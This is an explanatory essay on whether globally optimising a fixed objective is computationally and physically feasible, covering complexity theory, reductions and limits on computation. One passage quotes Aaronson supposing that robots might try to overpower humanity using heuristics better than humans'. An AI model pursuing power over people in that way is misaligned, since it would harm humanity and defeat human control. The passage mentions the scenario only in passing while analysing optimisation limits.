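# Why global optimisation for a fixed objective is computationally intractable, and whether physical limits rule it out

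## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Global optimisation is the search for the best of all possible solutions to a problem. It usually starts with writing down an objective, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An objective is fixed if it never changes. A chess player who cares only about winning has a fixed objective for the length of the game. The idealised agent in textbook decision theory has one for life and always takes the available action that ranks highest by it.

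An old argument holds that no real agent can globally optimise for a fixed objective over a long future. The possible courses of action are too many to check, the best of them is too hard to compute, and chaos prevents the agent from foreseeing the consequences. The computational part is a long-standing objection to the theory of rational choice. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that in most situations neither people nor machines could carry out the maximisation that the theory assumes. Heninger and Johnson (2023) address the part about chaos in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Some critics have drawn a practical conclusion about artificial intelligence, which the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs in order to reject it. None of these authors defends the whole argument, which runs as follows.

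1. Possible courses of action multiply exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which outcomes count.
2. Physics bounds the computation available, so no agent can check them all.
3. No algorithm avoids the difficulty.
4. Chaos makes the distant consequences of a plan unknowable.
5. So no agent can make all its choices serve one objective.
6. So a maximiser of a fixed objective is impossible, or too weak to matter.

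Statements 5 and 6 are conclusions, but neither follows from the earlier statements alone, so it makes sense to count them as premises too. Reaching 5 requires assuming that choices serve an objective only if they are the best possible choices, and reaching 6 requires assuming that an agent who falls short of the best does so by enough to matter.

### A delivery round

Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit five customers and come back. Customers A and B live in a village 10 km east of the depot. C, D and E live in a village 10 km to the west. Any two customers in the same village are 1 km apart, and the drive between the villages is 20 km. The objective is to drive as little as possible, so each route's score is minus its length in kilometres.

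A plan is a sequence of actions chosen in advance, here the order of visits the dispatcher writes down before the van leaves. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible history of observations, for example "if nobody answers at C, go on to D and E, then try C again before leaving the village". The horizon is five deliveries if only today's round counts, but much longer if a late parcel today can lose the firm a customer next month.

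The plan A, B, C, D, E takes 10 + 1 + 20 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 43 km. No order is shorter, because every round needs two 10 km legs at the depot and at least one crossing between the villages. The plan is therefore a global optimum, meaning that no possible solution is better. It is one of 24 orders that tie at 43 km.

Suppose the dispatcher starts from A, C, D, E, B instead. The van crosses between the villages twice and drives 62 km. She tries to improve the plan by swapping neighbouring stops. Swapping C with D, or D with E, leaves the distance unchanged, and either of the other two swaps raises it to 81 km. Her plan is a local optimum: it is at least as good as its near variants, but 19 km longer than the best plan. Which variants count as "near" depends on the changes she tries. If she also considered moving a single stop to any place in the list, she would find the 43 km round in one move,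 by putting B next to A.

With five customers, she could check every order. There are five choices for the first stop, four for the second, and so on. The number of orders is the product of these choices, and it grows quickly as customers are added.

| Stops | Possible orders | Time to check all, at a billion per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 120 | about a tenth of a microsecond |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | under 4 milliseconds |
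| 20 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | about 77 years |

(If a round and its reverse count as the same, halve everything.)

Premise 1 generalises this. An agent with *b* possible actions at each of *T* steps has *b*<sup>*T*</sup> plans. The number of policies grows faster, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a horizon of five steps gives 32 plans but 2<sup>31</sup> policies, about 2.1 billion. A single decision can also have a very large number of options. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that a shopper choosing among ten goods faces 1,024 possible bundles, and that an American supermarket stocks over 40,000 different items. The number of possible bundles in that supermarket has more than 12,000 digits.

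Counting the candidates proves little by itself. Twenty parcels also have 2.4 billion billion possible orders, but merge sort, a standard method, can sort them by weight with at most 69 comparisons, leaving almost all of those orders unexamined. Exhaustive search (checking every candidate) is hopeless for both sorting and routing, but sorting doesn't need it. So premises 1 and 2 support the argument only in combination with premise 3, and premise 2, whose physical side concerns energy, speed and time, matters only where no method is much better than exhaustive search.

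### Three meanings of "optimise"

In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (Eurasia Review, 2026) recounts the later history of that route, which shows the difference between three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "optimise".

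Helsgaun's route was good when he found it, and anyone could compare it with a rival by adding up the distances. This is optimising in the relative sense of doing better than rivals, or better than before. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so the route was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of one per cent. This is optimising in the sense of coming provably close. In May 2004 the proven lower limit reached the length of Helsgaun's route, which established it as the exact global optimum. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine of the period. The route stayed the same throughout, so the proofs made no difference to a driver following it.

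Most of the theorems behind premise 3 concern the exact optimum. Some also rule out coming provably close: Bossaerts and colleagues note that for many problems a guaranteed approximation is as hard to compute as the optimum itself. Neither kind of theorem stops one haulier from finding shorter routes than another. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, applies this to robots that might try to overpower humanity. They would not need to solve every hard problem efficiently, only to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave to people. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works and guarantees nothing.)

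This matters for premise 6. "Impossible" may be right for an agent that always finds the exact optimum, but "too weak to matter" is a claim about relative performance, which doesn't follow from theorems about exact optima without further argument. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, prefers computational hardness to "intelligence" as a basis for judging what AI can do, because hardness has a real definition. That definition always applies to a particular task, though, and "find the best route" is a different task from "find a better route than the competition".

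### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An instance is one case of a problem, such as one list of addresses and the distances between them.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For an input of size *n*, the algorithm never needs more than *kn*<sup>*c*</sup> steps, where *k* and *c* are constants. Computer scientists usually call such problems tractable. Exponential step counts eventually grow much faster than polynomial ones. At *n* = 50, an algorithm that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 2,500, and one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about a million billion. At a billion steps per second, the second algorithm runs for 13 days. At *n* = 100, it runs for thousands of times the age of the universe.

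**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that one can check quickly. "Is there a round of at most 43 km?" is in NP because anyone can add up the legs of a proposed round. A "no" answer need not have a short proof, which is why the Swedish route took fourteen months to certify. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question, known as P versus NP, though most specialists expect them to differ.

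In October and November 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, and then proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Eurasia Review is right that neither result settles P versus NP itself. A day after his post on VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". That is an expert's hunch, and premise 3 still rests in large part on an unproved conjecture.

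A problem is **NP-hard** if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. One example is finding the shortest delivery round. If P differs from NP, NP-hard problems are intractable, meaning that no algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time on all instances.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. All of NP lies inside it, because a machine can try candidates one at a time and reuse the same memory. Problems that involve reacting to events as they unfold are often as hard as any in PSPACE. One example is deciding whether the dispatcher has a policy that gets every parcel delivered by noon, whichever roads turn out to be shut along the way. PSPACE may well be larger than NP, but nobody has proved that either.

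An **undecidable** problem is one that no algorithm can solve in all cases, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing gave the standard example in the 1930s, when he proved that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever stop. His result holds whether or not P equals NP.

### What a hardness theorem covers

Most hardness theorems concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size. They describe how the work grows as instances get larger, not how long one particular problem will take. For any single list of addresses, there is a program that solves it instantly by printing the right answer. The difficulty lies in finding that program, or in writing one that works for every list. So NP-hardness is compatible with what happened in Sweden, which involved only one map.

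The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that we learn nothing practical from complexity theory about the limits of people or machines, because its results mainly concern fully general algorithms and limiting behaviour. The description of the results is fair, but "nothing practical" seems too strong. Bossaerts and colleagues report an experiment on the knapsack problem, in which people were given 10 to 12 items, each with a value and a weight, and had to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. The researchers graded each instance by how many items a person must choose correctly before a simple rule (take whatever offers the most value per unit of weight) completes the best packing. About 77% of participants found the optimum when the simple rule sufficed from the start, compared with about 7% when four items had to be right first.

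Computational difficulty affected what these people could do. But the instances were all of nearly the same size and all belonged to the same NP-hard problem, so nobody could have predicted who would solve which instances just from knowing that the problem was NP-hard. We need to know what sort of instance a real decision is before we can apply premise 3 to it. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that people may never meet the worst cases, but add that many of the real-world instances researchers have examined were hard.

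### Missing computation and missing information

The knapsack problem also illustrates a purely computational limit. Bossaerts and colleagues work through an instance with ten items and a weight limit of 265. The best choice is the second, fifth and eighth items, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. The list of values and weights contains everything needed to work this out, so someone who does not know the answer lacks only computation. Ten items are an easy case, but each extra item doubles the number of possible sets.

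They compare this with a problem about ten securities. Chance decides whether each one eventually pays a dollar or nothing, and in each period the buyer receives a signal about each security that is right 70% of the time. Without signals, no amount of calculation helps her. She needs more observations, and after thirty periods she can tell fairly well which securities will pay.

Premises 1 to 3 concern answers that exist but take too much computation to find, while premise 4 concerns answers that depend on facts nobody can measure. Heninger and Johnson separate the two by imagining an intelligence with unlimited computing power that is still bound by physical law. It could not forecast the weather in detail far ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. They also allow that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the details are not,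 though in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. "Unknowable" in premise 4 is therefore stronger than their case supports if it is meant to cover averages as well as details.

The two kinds of limit also affect a maximiser differently. An agent who lacks information can still aim for the highest expected utility, which is the average of the objective over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She will sometimes be unlucky, but the best choice given what she knows is still well defined. A shortage of computation can keep her from finding even that choice. Fixing one shortage need not help with the other. A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would leave next month's weather as uncertain as before, and the dispatcher would still have 2.4 billion billion ways to visit twenty customers even with perfect instruments.

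## Could any physical computer check every possible plan?

A physical computer could check every possible plan only if the plans were short. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations since the Big Bang. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, that is enough to check every plan of up to 120 steps. Premise 2 is therefore true of exhaustive search. Physicists dispute some of the bounds behind this premise, but each extra step multiplies the number of plans by ten, so a bound wrong by a factor of a thousand would change the limit by only three steps.

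### Energy

Suppose a memory cell might hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states of the machine have become one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states of an isolated system, so the difference between them must persist somewhere. If it doesn't persist elsewhere in the memory, it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat for each erased bit. It is *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 (Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

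That is a tiny amount of energy, but a long search uses it many times. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, or roughly 5.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules over a billion years. With all of that energy, a search that erased only one bit per plan could check about 2 × 10<sup>54</sup> plans.

Lloyd points out that Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information, although John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must give off this much heat. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 loses no information, so in principle it can be done without giving off any heat. The minimum heat also falls with temperature. A computer in deep space, at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, would have to give off only a hundredth as much heat per bit and could check plans two steps longer.

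### Speed

Other bounds limit how fast a machine can run, regardless of how much heat it gives off. In *Self-Organizing Systems-1962* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. A machine of mass *m* has at most *mc*<sup>2</sup> of energy for encoding its signals, where *c* is the speed of light. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that two energy levels must differ by at least *h*/Δ*t* for anyone to tell them apart within a time Δ*t*, where *h* is Planck's constant. Dividing the machine's maximum energy by this minimum difference, and then by Δ*t*, gives at most *mc*<sup>2</sup>/*h* bits per second.

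He applied this limit to optimisation. An objective that depends on 300 yes-or-no variables has 2<sup>300</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit, would need more than 50 million years to process one bit for each input.

The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that other physicists have largely disputed Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd calls it a fallacy that measuring energy precisely must take a long time. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin (1998) derived a similar number by a sounder argument. They proved that a quantum system whose average energy is *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time *h*/4*E* to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish perfectly from its present one.

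The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies *E*<sub>n</sub>, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let *p*<sub>n</sub> be the weight of each component and let *ħ* = *h*/2π. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *p*<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−i*E*<sub>n</sub>*t*/*ħ*</sup>,

and the two states are perfectly distinguishable when *S* = 0. For every *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this to each component and averaging gives

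Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*.

When *S* = 0, its real part and its imaginary part both vanish, so 4*Et*/*h* must be at least 1.

A system passing through a long series of distinct states can sustain only half of this maximum rate, or 2*E*/*h*, which is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors slows each one and leaves the total rate the same.

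Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If it could use its entire mass as energy and ran at the faster of the two rates, it would perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of matter in its ordinary atomic form, Lloyd estimates a limit of about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second.

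These figures assume something the theorem doesn't prove, that each logical step must take the machine to a state fully distinguishable from the last. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a counterexample. In Jordan's design, the states before and after each step overlap almost completely, so the machine can perform any number of steps while passing through only about three distinguishable states. The ratio of its speed to its energy has no upper limit. Jordan doubts that our universe permits unlimited speed. He suggests that one could recover a ceiling by also assuming a limit on how densely qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) can be packed and how fast signals travel between them, or perhaps a limit on how strongly they interact. The estimate of 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> therefore depends on extra assumptions about how computers work, not on energy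 alone.

Accounting for gravity lowers the estimates. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, points out that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A signal needs time to cross it, and shrinking the processor to reduce that time eventually turns it into a black hole. Gorelik concludes that a processor doing one thing at a time can handle at most about 10<sup>43</sup> bits per second, whatever its mass. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2006), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, calculate a limit of 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second for a one-kilogram serial machine. For Lloyd's machine, which works in parallel, their limit is about a thousand times lower than his. Exhaustive search is easy to divide among parallel processors, so the serial limits hardly affect it. The lower parallel limit shortens the plans that can be searched exhaustively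 by three steps.

### Memory

Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on information storage by considering what happens when something falls into a black hole. The hole's surface area measures how much information it can hide, so the area must grow by enough to account for the information that fell in. A region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can therefore hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits.

Bekenstein's bound allows about 10<sup>42</sup> bits for a kilogram of matter in a litre. Lloyd gets a much lower figure, 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup>, by counting the possible states of hot radiation in the same volume. A black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound exactly and stores the most possible for its size, but a one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of only 1.5 × 10<sup>-27</sup> metres and would hold 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) rounds this up to 10<sup>17</sup>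 bits per kilogram and wrongly treats it as the most that any object of a given mass can store. Lloyd's one-litre computer has the same mass and far more memory.

Memory is rarely the obstacle to checking plans, because a machine can overwrite each plan with the next and keep only the best one so far. A 120-step plan with ten possible actions at each step fits in 399 bits.

### How far the computation reaches

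Lloyd calculated his figure for the universe by applying the Margolus-Levitin speed limit, over the age of the universe, to the energy of all the matter near enough for its light to have reached us. The answer simplifies to (*t*/*t*<sub>P</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is the age of the universe and *t*<sub>P</sub> is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds. Lloyd ignored small constant factors, so the exponent of 120 could be off by one or two. His figure also covers only the past. By the same formula, a universe ten times older could have performed a hundred times as many operations, although the formula assumes that matter governs the expansion throughout.

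Now suppose that an agent has *b* possible actions at each of *T* steps and can afford *N* operations, and that checking a plan takes one operation. It can check all *b*<sup>*T*</sup> plans only if *b*<sup>*T*</sup> is no larger than *N*. The longest horizon it can cover is therefore

*T* = log *N* / log *b*,

rounded down to a whole number. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the computation only adds to the horizon. With ten actions, a machine that is ten times faster gains one step.

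| Available computation | Operations | Plans, ten actions | Plans, two actions | Policies, two actions and two observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human-made computers up to about 2001 | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 31 steps | 103 steps | 6 steps |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter, for a year | 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 47 | 157 | 7 |
| A billion years of the Earth's sunlight, at Landauer's cost | 2 × 10<sup>54</sup> | 54 | 180 | 7 |
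| Lloyd's one-litre computer, for a year | 1.7 × 10<sup>58</sup> | 58 | 193 | 7 |
| The observable universe so far | 10<sup>120</sup> | 120 | 398 | 8 |

The first row uses Lloyd's own estimate for a typical computer of the time, about 10<sup>14</sup> elementary operations per second, which he deliberately set too high. At that rate, his kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10<sup>26</sup> times faster. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* treats the physical bounds as an upper limit on achievable intelligence. They may well be one, but they still allow for much faster machines. Exhaustive search would benefit unusually little from the extra speed, because a machine 10<sup>26</sup> times faster could look only 26 steps further ahead.

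The formula counts only one operation per plan, which understates the computation needed. If predicting the result of each plan takes a million operations, the horizons in the ten-action column shrink by six steps. A step also has no fixed length. 120 steps last five days for an agent that decides every hour, and 120 years for one that decides once a year. So the limit in years depends on how often the agent acts and how many options it considers each time.

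As the number of options at each step grows, the number of steps a search can plan ahead falls quickly. If a shopper has 1,024 possible bundles to choose from on each trip, a computer the size of the universe could check every plan for up to 39 trips. If the shopper can choose from the whole supermarket, it couldn't check every option for even one trip.

### Policies

Policies are much worse, because the number of possible histories itself grows exponentially. With two possible observations, there is one history before the first action, and there are two before the second, four before the third and so on. That makes 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 histories over *T* steps. If two actions are available after each history, the number of policies is

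2<sup>(2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1)</sup>.

At eight steps this is 2<sup>255</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>76</sup>. At nine steps it is 2<sup>511</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>153</sup>, far more than the 10<sup>120</sup> operations available in the universe. Squaring that limit, to 10<sup>240</sup> operations, would add just one step.

Memory is also a problem, because a full table of instructions for 105 steps needs more bits than Lloyd's one-litre computer can hold. Useful policies seldom need such a table. The dispatcher's rule about trying C again before leaving the village takes one sentence and covers many histories. But an agent that considers only rules short enough to write down does not check every possible plan.

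### Reversible and quantum computers

Landauer's limit applies only to lost information, so a computer can avoid it by never losing any. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so it erases nothing. A network of these gates can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can run reversibly, without losing information. Lloyd describes such a machine as drawing energy from a store, such as a battery, for each operation and then returning it.

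Real machines make errors, and correcting an error does erase information. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, and correcting each error erased one bit, the sunlight in the table would power about 2 × 10<sup>64</sup> operations. The horizon would rise from 54 steps to 64. Reversibility doesn't change the bounds on speed, which depend on how much energy a machine holds, not on how much it wastes. The figure of 10<sup>120</sup> comes from a speed bound, so it already applies to a universe that wastes no energy.

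Quantum search offers a bigger gain. Finding the one right candidate among *N* unordered ones takes an ordinary computer about *N*/2 checks on average. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that needs about (π/4)√*N*. The machine starts in a combination of all the candidates, each with an amplitude of 1/√*N*. The square of a candidate's amplitude is the probability that a measurement will find it. Each round flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, this raises the right candidate's amplitude by about 2/√*N* per round. After about (π/4)√*N* rounds, a measurement will almost certainly find the right candidate. A variant of the algorithm finds the candidate with the highest score.

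Taking the square root of the number of checks doubles the horizon, so 10<sup>120</sup> operations would cover 240 steps with ten possible actions at each step. For policies with two actions and two observations, the horizon grows by only one step.

Even 240 steps is too optimistic, because it assumes that a single quantum computer performs all the rounds one after another. If *K* computers run *k* rounds each, they cover about *Kk*<sup>2</sup> candidates in total, not (*Kk*)<sup>2</sup>. At Gorelik's serial limit, one processor could have run about 4 × 10<sup>60</sup> rounds since the Big Bang. If 10<sup>120</sup> operations were divided among such processors, they could check every plan of about 180 steps.

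No quantum algorithm can do much better at the same task. Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that unstructured search needs on the order of √*N* checks on any quantum computer. One quantum check can involve every candidate at once, but only by giving each a small amplitude. After *k* checks, there is always some candidate for which being right or wrong changes the machine's state by at most about 2*k*/√*N*. Until *k* gets close to √*N*, the machine's output can't reliably show whether that candidate is the right one.

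The theorem applies only to unstructured search, where you can't learn anything about a candidate without checking it. Delivery routes do have structure, because a dispatcher who looks at a map can rule out millions of them at once for crossing between the villages too often. The theorem sets no limit on algorithms that use such information, whether they run on quantum or ordinary computers.

### Recent work on the physics of intelligence

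Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to extend these bounds to intelligence itself, arguing that heat limits how complex an agent's changes of internal state can be. The limit is roughly the number of bits that the agent has enough power to erase in the time available. Li claims in the abstract to have proved this limit, but introduces it in the main text as a postulate. Li measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the change, but does not show that the number of bits erased limits this length. A long program can run reversibly and erase no bits, and a very short one can erase a huge number.

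Another part of Li's argument is more useful for thinking about policies. Raw observations, such as camera images, vary so much that an agent would almost never receive the same one twice. To learn from experience, it has to group many of them together and ignore their differences. This also reduces the number of histories that a policy must cover. In the extreme case, an agent that treats all observations alike can only choose among plans.

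Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes defining an agent's intelligence as the amount of work it accomplishes towards a goal for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan also claims to extend Landauer's bound from energy to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, for systems that store information in a particular way. By this definition, ordinary exhaustive search is very unintelligent, since it discards an enormous amount of information to find one plan. But a definition can't establish whether a better method exists. Neither Li's postulate nor Fagan's definition changes the horizon formula.

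### Finding the best plan without checking the rest

In 1962 Bremermann wrote that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity" and would need better methods. One of his own test problems, linear programming, already had one. The task is to maximise a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. If there is a best solution, at least one lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Bremermann tried to solve small examples by simulated evolution, which worked for four variables but stalled at eight. George Dantzig's simplex method moves from one corner to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. It can stop there without visiting the remaining corners, because a local optimum in linear programming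 is always a global one.

Finding the shortest delivery round is a harder problem, and local optima can be misleading. Even so, the limits of exhaustive search are a poor guide to what people can solve. With 10<sup>120</sup> operations, exhaustive search could check every order of 80 stops but not of 81. The number of possible orders for the places on Helsgaun's Swedish tour has about 99,000 digits, yet researchers proved that no order gives a shorter route than his. They examined at most a tiny fraction of the orders, and no physical bound forbids that.

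## Can a clever algorithm find the exact best solution without checking everything?

For many problems it can, even when there are far too many candidates to check one by one. Suppose a driver has to cross a country with 20 rows of towns between her start and her destination. Each row has ten towns, and every town has a road to every town in the next row, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> routes. She can find the shortest by working backwards. She first labels each town in the last row with its distance to the destination. Then she moves back one row at a time. For each town, she adds the length of each of its ten onward roads to the label of the town it leads to, and keeps the smallest total as the new label. She does the same for the start, and after 1,910 additions in all she knows the shortest route.

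Richard Bellman named this method dynamic programming in the 1950s. It works because the best route onward from a town doesn't depend on how the driver got there. This limits what premise 1 can establish. The number of plans open to an agent may grow exponentially with the horizon, but if they all pass through the same few thousand situations, the work of finding the best plan grows only in proportion to the horizon.

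A delivery round is harder, because the best remaining route depends on which customers the van has already visited. In 1962 Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, applied the same idea to this problem. For each set of customers and each possible last stop, their method records only the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends at that stop. With 20 customers this takes about 100 million additions, which would take a tenth of a second on a computer that needs 77 years to check every order. But each extra customer slightly more than doubles the work. With 10<sup>120</sup> operations and enough memory, the method could handle 383 stops, compared with 80 for exhaustive search.

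Linear programming shows that one algorithm's worst case can be a misleading guide to how hard a problem is. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which Dantzig's simplex method visits every corner, so its running time can grow exponentially. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the simplex method still solves real problems in reasonable time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always solves linear programs in polynomial time. Premise 3 therefore needs a reason to think that every method fails, not just the ones people have tried.

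### How a reduction proves hardness

Nobody can inspect every possible algorithm, so complexity theorists compare problems with each other. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B could then be used to solve A quickly too, so if A is hard, B must be hard as well. A reduction in the other direction, from B to A, would show only that B is no harder than A.

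*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a small puzzle with three on/off switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. We can turn this into a problem about adding numbers by using eight five-digit numbers. In each number, the first three digits stand for the switches and the last two for the rules.

| Choice | Number |
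| --- | --- |
| Switch 1 on | 10010 |
| Switch 1 off | 10000 |
| Switch 2 on | 01011 |
| Switch 2 off | 01000 |
| Switch 3 on | 00101 |
| Switch 3 off | 00100 |
| Filler for rule 1 | 00010 |
| Filler for rule 2 | 00001 |

The question is now whether some of these numbers add up to exactly 11,122. No column can total more than 3, so nothing carries into the next column. The three 1s in the target require exactly one number for each switch, either "on" or "off". Each 2 requires at least one switch to satisfy the corresponding rule, because the filler contributes only 1. If only switch 2 is on, the switches give 10000 + 01011 + 00100 = 11,111, and the two fillers bring this to 11,122. If every switch is off, the total can't exceed 11,111.

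The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. We can turn it into a knapsack problem by making each number an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and setting the weight limit to the target, 11,122. The best packing is worth 11,122 if the switch puzzle has a solution, and less if it doesn't.

In the general version of the puzzle, 3-SAT, each rule lists an on or off setting for up to three switches. The same translation works if each rule gets two fillers and a 3 in the target. With *n* switches and *m* rules, it produces 2*n* + 2*m* numbers of *n* + *m* digits each, which a computer can write down quickly. So knapsack is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

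3-SAT is itself at least as hard as everything in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin established this in the early 1970s by describing a computer's work as a switch puzzle. Imagine a program that checks a proposed solution to some problem. Give each memory cell at each moment its own switch, and write rules that force every moment to follow from the one before and the program to end by accepting. The switches have a valid setting exactly when an acceptable solution exists. (If no rule mentions more than two switches, as in the small example, a fast algorithm exists. The hardness begins at three.)

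This reduction turns a puzzle with hundreds of switches into a knapsack problem with numbers hundreds of digits long. When the numbers are small, dynamic programming solves knapsack easily by recording the best value achievable at each total weight. With 100 items and a weight limit of 265, that takes about 26,500 steps, although there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> sets of items. A haulier who weighs parcels in whole kilograms therefore has an easy version of an NP-hard problem.

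### What remains unproved

Like routing, 3-SAT and knapsack are therefore intractable if P differs from NP. According to MathWorld, whether they differ is an open mathematical question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute also officially counted as unsolved as of 23 November 2026.

The limits proved so far are much weaker. One approach is to count the logic gates in the smallest circuit that solves a problem. To prove that P differs from NP, it would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs more gates than any polynomial allows. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the known results for general circuits had shown only that comparable problems need gates in proportion to the size of the input. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed an argument for a slightly higher bound in an OpenAI preprint of November 2026, for the problem of deciding whether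 a list contains duplicates. Specialists have yet to confirm the argument, and even if it is right, the bound is still far from exceeding every polynomial.

Neither answer to P versus NP would settle which problems can be solved in practice. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) notes that a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. An algorithm that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps is polynomial, but it would be slower than trying all 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings until *n* reached almost 1,000, when both would need about 10<sup>300</sup> steps. A proof that P ≠ NP might not rule out an algorithm that takes *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup> steps. Its running time would grow faster than any polynomial, but for *n* = 100, at a billion steps per second, the algorithm would finish in under six hours.

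### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture that would rule out such algorithms. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form, which says that for some constant *c* > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* switches in 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, even with an extra factor that is polynomial in the length of the input. Algorithms faster than checking every setting already existed. The catalogue entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists the record in August 2026 as about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps. For 100 switches that is roughly 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps, compared with 10<sup>30</sup> possible settings. If the ETH is true, further improvements can't bring the base of the exponent arbitrarily close to 1.

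It now appears to be false. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 have a running time of

2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>,

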